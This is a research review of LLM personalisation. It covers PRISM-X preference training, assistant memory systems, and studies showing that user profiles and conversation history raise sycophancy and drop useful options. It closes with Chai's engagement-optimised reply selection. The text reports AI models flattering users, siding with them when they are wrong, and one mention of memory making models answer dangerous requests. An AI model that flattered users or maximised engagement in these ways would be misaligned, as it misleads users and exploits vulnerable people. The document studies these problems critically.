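The first term uses the embedding of the person who made the choice and teaches the model her individual preferences. The second uses the same two answers but replaces her embedding with a generic one shared by all users. It teaches the model the preferences people have in common, and the generic embedding is then used for anyone whose ratings the model has never seen. The number α sets the balance between the terms, and β limits drift from the reference model, as in ordinary DPO. Kirk and colleagues set both to 0.5.

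Suppose user A now always prefers the short answer and user B the long one. The generic term can't fit both preferences, so its margin stays at 0 and its loss at 0.69. With A's embedding in front, however, the model can learn a margin of 4 in favour of the short answer, and with B's, a margin of 4 in favour of the long one. Each margin gives a loss of 0.13. The combined loss is 0.41 per choice, compared with 0.69 for a pooled model.

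The pooled model was trained on the same pairs with ordinary DPO, without the users' identities. It could still learn some differences between people indirectly, because people who ask about different things rate responses to different kinds of prompts.

A third version described the user in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For some participants, the description gave demographic facts such as age and employment. For others, it added the person's own account of how an AI should behave and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices. The shorter descriptions averaged 175 tokens and the longer ones 581, compared with ten for the learned embedding.

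### Two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants came back. They were born in 52 countries, though about two in five were from Britain or the United States. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 32 percent. But when they were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still represented them, so their old ratings were probably still a fair guide to their tastes.

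Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which: the individually trained one, the pooled one, one with a description of the user in its prompt, and an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. Both trained versions started from this Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters and which Meta has released for anyone to use. The prompted version used either the same model or one with 70 billion parameters.

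One of the four rounds let the participant choose the topic. The others covered the participant's values, a controversial subject, and the participant's emotional wellbeing, which was missing from the 2023 data. In each round, the participant typed an opening message, saw four answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said what they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

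| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with unmodified Llama | Weekly bid compared with unmodified Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individuals | 31.8 percent | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5 percent | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified Llama | 22.0 percent | 0 | 0 |
| User described in the prompt | 17.7 percent | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone achieved about three quarters of the gain in ratings. Learning about individuals added 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, the individually trained model beat the pooled one in only 51 percent of comparisons.

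Even the 1.46-point gap is uncertain, because server faults disrupted almost 7 percent of conversations and affected the pooled model more often than the others. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and also tried excluding the affected data. Excluding every round with a fault shrinks the gap to about 0.7 points, and excluding every participant who encountered one shrinks it to about 0.4, both small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

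Returning participants may have asked the same kinds of question as before, in which case the pooled model had already learned what suited them. There was also little data on each person, as Chen and colleagues found with the 2023 ratings. And people may have agreed on much of what makes a good short answer. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation helped most where users disagreed most, and that almost every method did about equally well on a set of Reddit summaries whose readers had similar tastes. In PRISM-X, all four models had instructions to keep answers to around 50 words, which gave users less reason to disagree about length.

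The failure of the prompted version is harder to generalise from because it used fairly small open models and simple prompts. Kirk and colleagues expect the approach to work better in leading commercial assistants. Oddly, when both were given a user description, the 70-billion-parameter model scored six points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The prompted version also wrote the shortest answers. Its opening answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for unmodified Llama and about 355 for the two trained models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the individually trained model's lead over unmodified Llama from 5.78 points to 3.26, and the pooled model's from 4.33 to 2.54.

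Kirk and colleagues think the remaining lead shows that individual training did more than lengthen answers. But the pooled model also kept a lead, so the gap between the two trained models is a better test of individual learning. After adjusting for length, that gap is about 0.7 points. There is no gap in the rankings, where each trained model's odds of coming first are 1.19 times those of unmodified Llama.

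### Flattery that people reward

To find out what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 for several traits, including sycophancy, relationship-seeking (behaving like a companion, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences) and specificity (giving concrete content that fitted the user's situation). The trained models scored higher on all three, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of these traits.

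The last column of this table multiplies the two before it, as a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to the ratings.

| Trait | Increase in the trained models | Rating points per unit | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 points |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 points |

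People mostly rewarded detail, some of it useful and some of it perhaps just more text. They also rewarded flattery, even though training had already made the models more flattering. Another round of training on such ratings would probably make the models flatter users even more.

The increases were modest. Even the individually trained model averaged only 3.09 out of 10 for sycophancy. The comparison group combined unmodified Llama with the prompted version, which had the lowest scores, so the rise over unmodified Llama alone must have been smaller than the rise shown in the table. GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it graded the same conversation again, but that doesn't show that people would have noticed the same flattery.

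When one of the trained models wrote a more sycophantic reply, the user's next message tended to be slightly more sycophantic too. More sycophantic messages from users also tended to be followed by slightly more sycophantic replies. Relationship-seeking followed the same pattern. A user who warmly thanks an assistant for advice about her bills may therefore get a warmer and less critical answer if she next asks about a loan.

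The experiment gives little reason to blame personalisation for this. The individually trained model had the highest average sycophancy and relationship-seeking, but the tests for both traits put it in the same group as the model trained on pooled ratings. They cannot establish whether learning about individuals made it more sycophantic than pooled training would have. Pooled ratings from people who knew they were judging chatbots seem to be enough to produce the effect.

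The small benefit from individual training doesn't mean that knowledge about individuals is harmless. The models learned which answers people liked, but they weren't trained to find a user's weak points or given a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the experiment doesn't show how useful the same knowledge would be to a seller. The conversations were also too short to reveal how flattery affects people over weeks.

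Participants tended to write more to the individually trained model and were more likely to speak to it first. But the model that received the most attention or text from a participant matched their stated preference only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A company that inferred preferences from this behaviour instead of ratings would often have picked the wrong model for the person.

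### Safety losses in personal reward models

Personalising a model can also make it lose abilities it already had. Dong and colleagues call this the personalisation tax, and the drop of up to 20 percent mentioned earlier comes from their attempt to measure it. They took a reward model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and tuned copies of it to individual users' preferences. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

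On two of the three datasets, the tuned copies became much better at predicting what their users would choose, but worse at recognising the safe or correctly reasoned answer. This is probably because the new training data contained little about safety, so the tuning could overwrite what the model had learned before. A developer who used such a reward model to train an assistant would reward unsafe answers more often.

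Both of those datasets had artificial users. In one, the users were designed to have opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and in the other, each user was a reward model. The third dataset contained five real people's judgements of Reddit summaries. Tuning on it hardly changed the safety and reasoning scores, but it also hardly improved predictions of those people's choices, since they mostly agreed with one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with real people who disagree strongly, who also have the most to gain from personalisation.

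### Asking people and inferring things about them

After the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about six ways of personalising an assistant. Participants rated how useful each would be, whether it would leave them in control, and how comfortable they would feel with it. The scores below are approximate averages over the three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of information | Active or passive | Acceptability |
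|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic facts | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | Passive | 36 |

Active methods, which ask the user, averaged 74.2. Passive methods, which infer things about her, averaged 52.5, or about 58 with the camera excluded. Participants thought chat history, which commercial assistants already use, would be almost as useful as their own instructions but would leave them with much less control.

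People's acceptance of a method is a poor guide to its safety. They found ratings of answers among the most acceptable sources of information about their preferences, but training on those ratings made the models more sycophantic. Users who score answers know they are giving information, but they may not realise that their scores favour answers that agree with them.

### Simulated users

Much of the research on personalisation avoids the cost of recruiting people by having a language model play the user. To test this method, Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes. The simulated users' overall scores for the four models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores.

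Simulated users did much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40 percent of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32 percent of the time when it held its own conversations in their place. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but they ranked their highest-rated model first in 69 percent of cases. Simulated users holding their own conversations were also affected by the order of the models in the prompt, ranking the first one best 45 percent of the time and the last one only 7 percent.

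The simulated conversations would also have hidden the escalation of flattery. The model became less sycophantic as the simulated user became more so, whereas the opposite happened with real people. A test like this one could therefore miss the problem even if developers did not tune their systems to a regulator's simulated people, as Critch and Krueger feared they would. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and its instructions were simple, so a newer model with more detailed instructions may simulate users better.

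Newer models still struggle with the related task of judging personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained for this task correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings, and that GPT-5.4 and a recent Claude model did about as well. The trained human raters agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any single judge could do. They were also rating on behalf of other users, who are the only people who can say whether an answer suits them.

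### Learning from fewer examples

If a shortage of ratings limited individual training in PRISM-X, methods that need fewer ratings could make such training more powerful. That would help people with unusual tastes, but it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit a user they had little data on.

One approach is to train a model to be easy to adapt. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores answers with a weighted mix of shared reward functions, much as PRISM-X mixes shared components into an embedding. For each training user, the method sets aside a few comparisons, adjusts the weights using the others, and tests how well the result predicts the ones set aside. It then changes the shared functions and the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better, with extra emphasis on users who are hard to predict. A new user begins with those starting weights and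 needs to provide only a few comparisons, whereas PRISM-X would give her the generic embedding.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) goes further, with a system that adapts to a user within a single session without changing the model's weights. The example is a tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. A student asks 24 questions and, for each one, chooses between answers in two styles. The system starts with no data. From finished sessions, it learns what kinds of student there are. It uses this to make a first estimate of each new student's preferences, then revises the estimate after every choice. Compared with showing styles at random, this cut the avoidable gap between the answers shown and the student's best option by 44 to 48 percent.

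All of those students were simulated. In Puech et al., two of the three authors judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described student would. The simulation agreed with them on about 74 percent, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This tests whether a language model can follow a written description of a student, but real students don't come with a description, and PRISM-X gives reason to doubt that a simulation will choose as a particular person would.

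Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of ratings needed from a whole group. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) collect up to 500 comparisons and use them to train a probe, a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe then labels 50,000 more pairs, which a developer uses to train a model as usual. Models trained this way did better than models trained on the 500 comparisons alone, and in most settings they were competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. However, the training tests used mainstream datasets, so they don't establish that the method works for a group with unusual tastes.

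The method is most useful where existing assistants are bad at identifying what a group wants, and Galatolo and Beloucif found signs of this in the PRISM data. They grouped participants by location and age and examined how models represented the answers each group had chosen or rejected. Chosen and rejected answers formed distinct clusters in models without preference training, but the distinction was much weaker or gone in the versions that developers had already tuned to standard preferences.

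## Memory in commercial assistants and its effect on their answers

Commercial assistants personalise mainly by describing the user in the prompt, the method that did worst in PRISM-X. But they have far more information about each user than that experiment had. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can draw on months of a user's conversations, and ChatGPT and Gemini can also consult users' email if they connect it.

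### How a passing remark ends up in a prompt

Suppose the user with money worries mentions in March that her rent has gone up, and in May opens a new chat to ask about phone plans. The language model itself keeps nothing from March, because chatting with it doesn't change its weights. Other software has to bring the remark back:

1. During or after the March chat, a model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, such as the higher rent.
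2. The system stores them as separate notes or works them into a running summary about her.
3. When she asks about phone plans, the system searches what it has stored for anything relevant.
4. It puts the results into the prompt next to the company's instructions and her question, and the model answers with all three in front of it.

A common way to search is to compare meanings. A program turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and h, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. It then calculates

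similarity = (q · h) / (|q| × |h|)

Here q · h means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and dividing by the magnitudes |q| and |h| keeps the score between −1 and 1. The system retrieves the passages that score highest. This finds text on the same subject as the question, whether or not that text should change the answer.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, usually after a strong hint such as a request to remember a trip, and the notes went out of date. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and writes memories from them without being asked. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a much stronger version that can change a memory from "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" once the trip is over.

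Claude used to summarise a user's conversations once a day, but since August 2026 it has saved short files on separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Subscribers can also ask it to search their old chats. Gemini can search a user's other Google products. In an example from Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, a driver needs a minivan's licence plate number and Gemini finds it in a photo. Google warns that users may encounter "over-personalization".

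Assistants use chats to learn about individual users, but companies can also pool the same chats as training data. OpenAI may train on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user opts out in settings. Google trains Gemini on prompts and answers after filtering out or obscuring personal details, but not directly on the emails and photos that Gemini accesses.

### What users can see, delete and move

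Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and sometimes a list of the chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, either may be incomplete. To remove a fact such as her rent, a user would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she mentioned it, and any file or email that repeats it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention the rent less often but doesn't delete the source.

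Claude lists everything it remembers by topic, which makes its memories easier to check. However, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to, but Claude never stores some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

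These controls provide much of what Gârbacea asked for, but they deal with facts rather than how those facts affect an answer. A list of sources can show the user that ChatGPT used her old chats, but not what it would have written without them. She could get some idea by asking again in a temporary chat with personalisation off, though two answers can also differ by chance.

Users can also take their memories to a competitor. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* gives them a prompt to paste into their old assistant, requesting every stored instruction, personal detail, project and preference, in the user's own words where possible. They then paste the reply into Claude's memory settings. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in 2026. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* reported that it also accepts entire chat histories in files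 of up to 5 gigabytes. Easier switching gives companies a reason to treat users well, but any wrong guesses about the user may transfer too.

OpenAI judges its memory system by whether ChatGPT remembers facts from earlier conversations, follows preferences and stays up to date. A system could do well on all three and still make ChatGPT agree with people too readily.

### Two weeks of real conversations

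Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real users. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for the questions they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models material from these conversations and asked them for advice about ten quarrels.

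The ten quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the asker in every case. One asker had gone to a hotel while a friend without a visa spent a 17-hour layover in the airport, and another had refused to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the asker had done anything wrong, and they call this agreement sycophancy.

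Each model answered with no context, with a student's own conversations, and with a memory profile, which another prompt had distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 percent | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 percent | +2 points | +33 points |
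| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 percent | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 percent | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 percent | +25 points | no significant change |

The 45 percent rise for Gemini is in percentage points. Adding a memory profile increased how often it sided with the user from about 3 times in 10 to about 3 times in 4.

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, even though it can't contain more about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise caused the difference, but they added it together with the profile, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Knowledge of the student doesn't seem to explain much of the rise. In the two models where the researchers checked, sycophancy did not depend significantly on how well the model had guessed the student's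 personality. Long, unrelated conversations with nothing about the student in them also raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

The researchers built their own memory profiles because outside developers can't run tests through the companies' memory features. A commercial system may choose and present facts more carefully than they did. The result for GPT-5.1 also suggests the effect is avoidable, at least on questions like these.

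### Why mirroring a user's views takes knowledge

Jain and colleagues also looked for a subtler kind of sycophancy, in which an assistant presents a subject from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. Adding the students' conversations to the prompt did not significantly change the ratings on average.

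It did make a difference for students whose politics the model could work out. The researchers asked each model to guess a student's views, and the student scored the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model didn't guess. For each extra point, explanations were closer to the student's views by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was therefore associated with explanations that were closer by about 0.4 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

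The likely reason is that the two kinds of sycophancy require different information. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" usually hopes to hear "no", so a model can please her without other information about her. To slant an explanation of tax policy towards her views, it needs evidence of her politics, which two weeks of questions about coursework and recipes may not provide. Claude's guesses about students' politics were at least somewhat accurate for 45 percent of them, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71 percent. The overall average includes both these students and those whose politics the model couldn't identify.

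The researchers didn't control how much each conversation revealed, so other differences between students could account for part of this pattern. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They stated users' preferences in profiles, so the models didn't have to guess them, and then reversed those preferences, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. The answer also switched sides in 94.8 percent of cases. A memory that records someone's political views would likewise remove an assistant's need to guess them, which is a good argument for Claude's default of not storing them.

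### A matching profile and personal conversation in general

Jain and colleagues didn't test whether a profile has to describe the right person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, in their October 2026 experiments. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They had also labelled the claim in each message in advance, so a model could agree with a sound claim without penalty. These are the average changes across 14 models:

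| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +7.0 points |
| Someone else's profile | little change |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Long technical text | −1.5 points |
| The person's own profile, then long technical text | +2.4 points |
| The person's own profile, then their conversation | +3.5 points |

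A profile therefore has to fit the person to have much effect, but personal conversation doesn't have to. The technical text, 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions, slightly reduced agreement, which seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that unrelated conversation raised it. Their unrelated conversations were chatbot exchanges about facts and writing tasks, which may be closer to personal chat than a long run of maths problems is. The two teams also tested mostly different models.

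The profile's effect shrank as more text separated it from the message. The profile added 7.0 points when it came immediately before the message, 3.9 when technical text came between them, and 1.8 when the person's own conversation did. Memory probably affects answers most at the start of a new chat, when the assistant has little else to read.

All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, but Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 0.3 points while GPT-4o Mini rose by 21.4. On average, the tone of the message mattered more than the profile. Without personal context, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of those whose writers seemed very open to it, so asking for criticism may do more to get an honest answer than deleting memories.

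Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied how training on a shared standard could make a model agreeable to everyone. Developers often use an AI judge to score answers against written criteria during training. The researchers had Claude write criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness still rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". After training on criteria like these, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values.

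The researchers picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, while 20 random ones sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. Human judges don't reliably prevent it. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In a dataset that recruited people with diverse values, participants slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

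### Irrelevant facts and missing options

Memory can make an answer worse without making it more flattering. Wang and colleagues gave 13 models a profile of ten facts about a user (such as age, job, finances, health and mood), passages from past conversations, or both. They chose questions that a model could answer well without knowing anything about the user. The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

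| | No personal information | Past conversations only | Profile only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal facts | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the user | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

Irrelevant facts are the easiest of these problems to notice. If the user in the example asks for 15 percent of 80 and gets advice about her rent along with the answer, she can see what went wrong. Models also sometimes turned factual answers into personal advice, and their accuracy on standard tests of maths and knowledge fell by up to 4.3 percent. When given a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 for leaving out irrelevant facts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

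Missing options are much harder to spot, and a user can't object to losing an option she never saw. To measure them, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles and collected every option that the models suggested for each request, usually about 20. They then marked which options would be useful to each user. The models mentioned 81 percent of the useful options without personal information, but only 43 percent with a profile. The options they dropped varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Personalisation is meant to narrow the list somewhat, since few people want to read 20 suggestions, but here it removed options that would have helped.

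Profiles did more damage than past conversations, perhaps because the test system always added the profile to the prompt but retrieved conversations only if a check first found that the question called for them. A similar check on profiles might help. Wang and colleagues had each model assess whether it needed the personal information before answering. When the prompt contained both profiles and past conversations, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant facts from 16 to 91.

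It did much less for the other problems. The share of useful options that GPT-5.4-mini mentioned rose from 39 to 45 percent, but it had been 87 percent without personal information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 15 to 34, but it had been almost 100 without personal information. Apparently, a fact about a user can still affect a model's answer after the model stops mentioning it.

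The sycophancy scores may exaggerate the problem, because they measured how far an answer moved towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer, and some of this movement is harmless. Six people checked a sample of the automated judgements and accepted about 85 percent of those on sycophancy. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories can also make models more willing to answer dangerous requests.

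### When personal facts make an answer safer

Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, found that knowing about the user can also prevent harm. The 43.2 percent improvement in safety scores that Luo and colleagues cited comes from this paper. Wu, Sun and colleagues worried that a sympathetic reply that comforts one person might endanger another who is suicidal. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Six models answered with and without a profile of the user. In one scenario, someone asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love, and the profile describes an anxious 23-year-old.

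Wu and colleagues had the answers scored from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances. The average rose from 2.8 to 4.0 when the models had the profile. Part of that gain is automatic, because an answer can hardly fit circumstances that the model doesn't know about. But an assistant also can't warn a user about a risk it doesn't know about, such as an allergy.

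A few well-chosen facts provided much of the benefit. Wu and colleagues built a system that identifies which facts matter most for a question and asks the user for them. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6 percent. An assistant could therefore become safer by asking for relevant facts when it needs them, without storing them permanently.

An assistant may know a fact about a user and still fail to use it. In *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024), simulated users told ten models about something like a severe allergy, asked a few trivia questions, and then asked excitedly about an activity that would put them at risk. Even models with a reputation for harmlessness sometimes recommended it. All the models did worse when the user mentioned a partner or friend who loved the activity. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless made little difference,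 but telling it to consider the user's personal risks and constraints helped a lot. These models are now old, but their tendency to put a user's wishes ahead of the user's safety resembles the sycophancy in the later studies.

Wang and colleagues' finding of harm is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding of benefit because the two teams tested different kinds of questions. The profiles were of the same kind, since Wang and colleagues built theirs with Wu and colleagues' method. In PENGUIN the best answer depends on who is asking, whereas Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions where it doesn't. The scoring also differs. Responding to a user's mood earns marks for empathy in PENGUIN, but it can count as irrelevant personalisation when the question is purely factual.

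The user with money worries could easily ask both kinds of question in one evening:

| Her question | What her money worries should change |
|---|---|
| Should I take out this loan? | The advice |
| Was I wrong to shout at my flatmate about the bills? | Perhaps the tone, but not the verdict |
| How does compound interest work? | Nothing |

All three are about money, so a system that searches its memory by subject could retrieve her worries each time.

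The companies' settings involve the same trade-off. Claude doesn't store health information by default, so it may suggest a recipe containing gluten to someone who mentioned an allergy in an earlier chat. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as its example of why a user might turn on memory for sensitive topics. OpenAI, by contrast, lets ChatGPT use limited context about a user in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off.

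Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems might leave the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. That could help with the question about the flatmate, but before the model began its answer, the system would have to recognise that the user might be in the wrong.

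## Chai Research: a chatbot trained to keep people talking

Chai Research set out to hold people's attention, whereas nobody had asked the models in the memory studies to flatter anyone. Its app lets people chat with AI characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It adapted the method OpenAI had used to make InstructGPT follow instructions, replacing the contractors' judgements with a record of whether users kept chatting. The models in the paper are long obsolete, but it remains the clearest published case of a company using an alignment method to raise engagement.

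### Labels that cost nothing

Paying contractors to rank answers is slow and expensive. Irvine and colleagues pointed out that people who use a chat app produce labels for free. They tried three kinds:

- **Continuing.** A reply counts as good if the user writes back. Later versions required two more messages, because a conversation can start to fail before the final reply.
- **Retrying.** A reply counts as bad if the user presses the button that asks for a different one.
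- **Stars.** The app asked users to rate about 5 percent of replies from one to four stars.

The first two are revealed preferences and cover every reply, so a conversation with 20 replies yields 20 training examples. The full dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply.

A reward model then learned to predict the label. It was a version of GPT-2, an old and small language model, and it read the end of the conversation together with a possible reply r:

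R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far)

Here y is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, so R(r) is the predicted chance that the reply is good. Training needs only a yes or no for each reply, whereas the 1952 formula needs someone to compare two answers.

### Sending the best of several replies

The reward model didn't change the chatbot's weights. For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote N different replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

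reply sent = the r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N} with the largest R(r)

This is called best-of-N selection. Suppose the user with money worries is chatting with a companion late at night, and types that she should go to sleep because she has to ring the bank in the morning. The chatbot writes three replies (the scores are invented):

| Possible reply | Predicted chance that she keeps talking |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well, and good luck with the bank." | 0.35 |
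| "Shall we plan what you'll say to them?" | 0.70 |
| "Before you go, there's something I've never told anyone." | 0.85 |

The app sends the third reply, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to keep her up. The first reply may be the best one for her, but replies like it would usually count as bad in the training data, because people who have gone to bed don't answer.

A small increase in the chance that a user answers each reply can make conversations much longer. If the chance is 90 percent, the average conversation contains 10 replies from the chatbot. At 93 percent, it contains 14.

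Chai's reward model was trained on pooled feedback and had no profile of her, but it took the latest part of her conversation as input, so its scores could depend on what she said about the bank. Doubling the length of that input from 128 to 256 tokens lengthened conversations by about 2.7 percent, and doubling it again made no measurable difference. A modern model might make much better use of months of stored chats than GPT-2 could of a few hundred words.

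### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested the method on its own users, randomly assigning them to the chatbot with or without a reward model. Most tests compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours. Chai then tested the best versions for 30 days on groups of at least 10,000 new users to measure retention, the share of people who come back.

Irvine and colleagues report that average conversation length rose by up to 70 percent and retention by more than 30 percent. These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have returned on day 30, about 13 did. The retention figure is better supported than the length figure. The largest gain in length in the paper's detailed results is 54 percent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The paper also still has placeholders where some numbers should be.

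The two headline figures also don't belong together. In the 30-day test, the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17 percent:

| A reply counted as good if the user … | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| kept talking | +23.6 percent | +12.1 percent |
| didn't ask for another reply | +3.6 percent | +24.7 percent |
| did both | +16.8 percent | +30.3 percent |

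Optimizing the chatbot to keep people talking lengthened conversations the most, but optimizing it to avoid replies that people rejected increased the number of returning users by twice as much. A company that wants people to return therefore has some reason to care whether they like the replies. This is only limited reassurance, because people also return to things they are trying to give up.

The researchers trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. At 24 million examples the gain was about 50 percent and still rising, although 14 points of it came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation. A company with many users can collect more of these examples every day without paying anyone.

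The averages leave out every conversation longer than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent had more than 500 and about 500 conversations had more than 5,000. Excluding these made statistical sense because a few of them would have dominated the average. But the length results therefore don't cover the heaviest users, who are the most likely to be harmed.

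The case fits Critch's 2020 prediction that companies would use preference learning to model their customers. It is weaker evidence that alignment researchers made Chai's work possible. Chai presented its work as an application of OpenAI's RLHF, but it left out the reinforcement learning. Social media companies had been ranking posts by predicted engagement for years, and best-of-N selection does the same with a model's replies. Chai could probably have built its system without InstructGPT.

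### What companion apps disclose about their training now

Chai's account of its progress is largely about keeping users. According to *Strategic Round II*, a company timeline, the reward model reached the app in March 2023 and led to a "huge boost" in 30-day retention. The next month, Chai moved to a larger chatbot, with 13 billion parameters, after finding that a bigger model deepened conversations and so kept more users. *Applied Research*, a page on Chai's website, lists reward models and DPO among the company's techniques and says that monetisation and engagement rise as its AI improves. A press release from PRUnderground (2026) reported that the company had revenue of over $100 million a year and a staff of about 15. Chai was then awaiting an App Store review and promoting a new safety system, while still describing the app as "the most engaging social AI".

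Earlier in the year, Chai (2026) had described a filter for harmful content and a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. Both can prevent serious harm, but neither does the reward model's job of scoring replies. All three replies to the woman who wanted to go to sleep would pass a content filter, and the app would still have to choose among them.

Meta has published much more detail about the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model built on these rankings provided most of the training signal. Meta found users' behaviour too noisy to be the main signal, but to help select training examples, it predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether they would write back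 within ten minutes. The second prediction is nearly the same as Chai's label.

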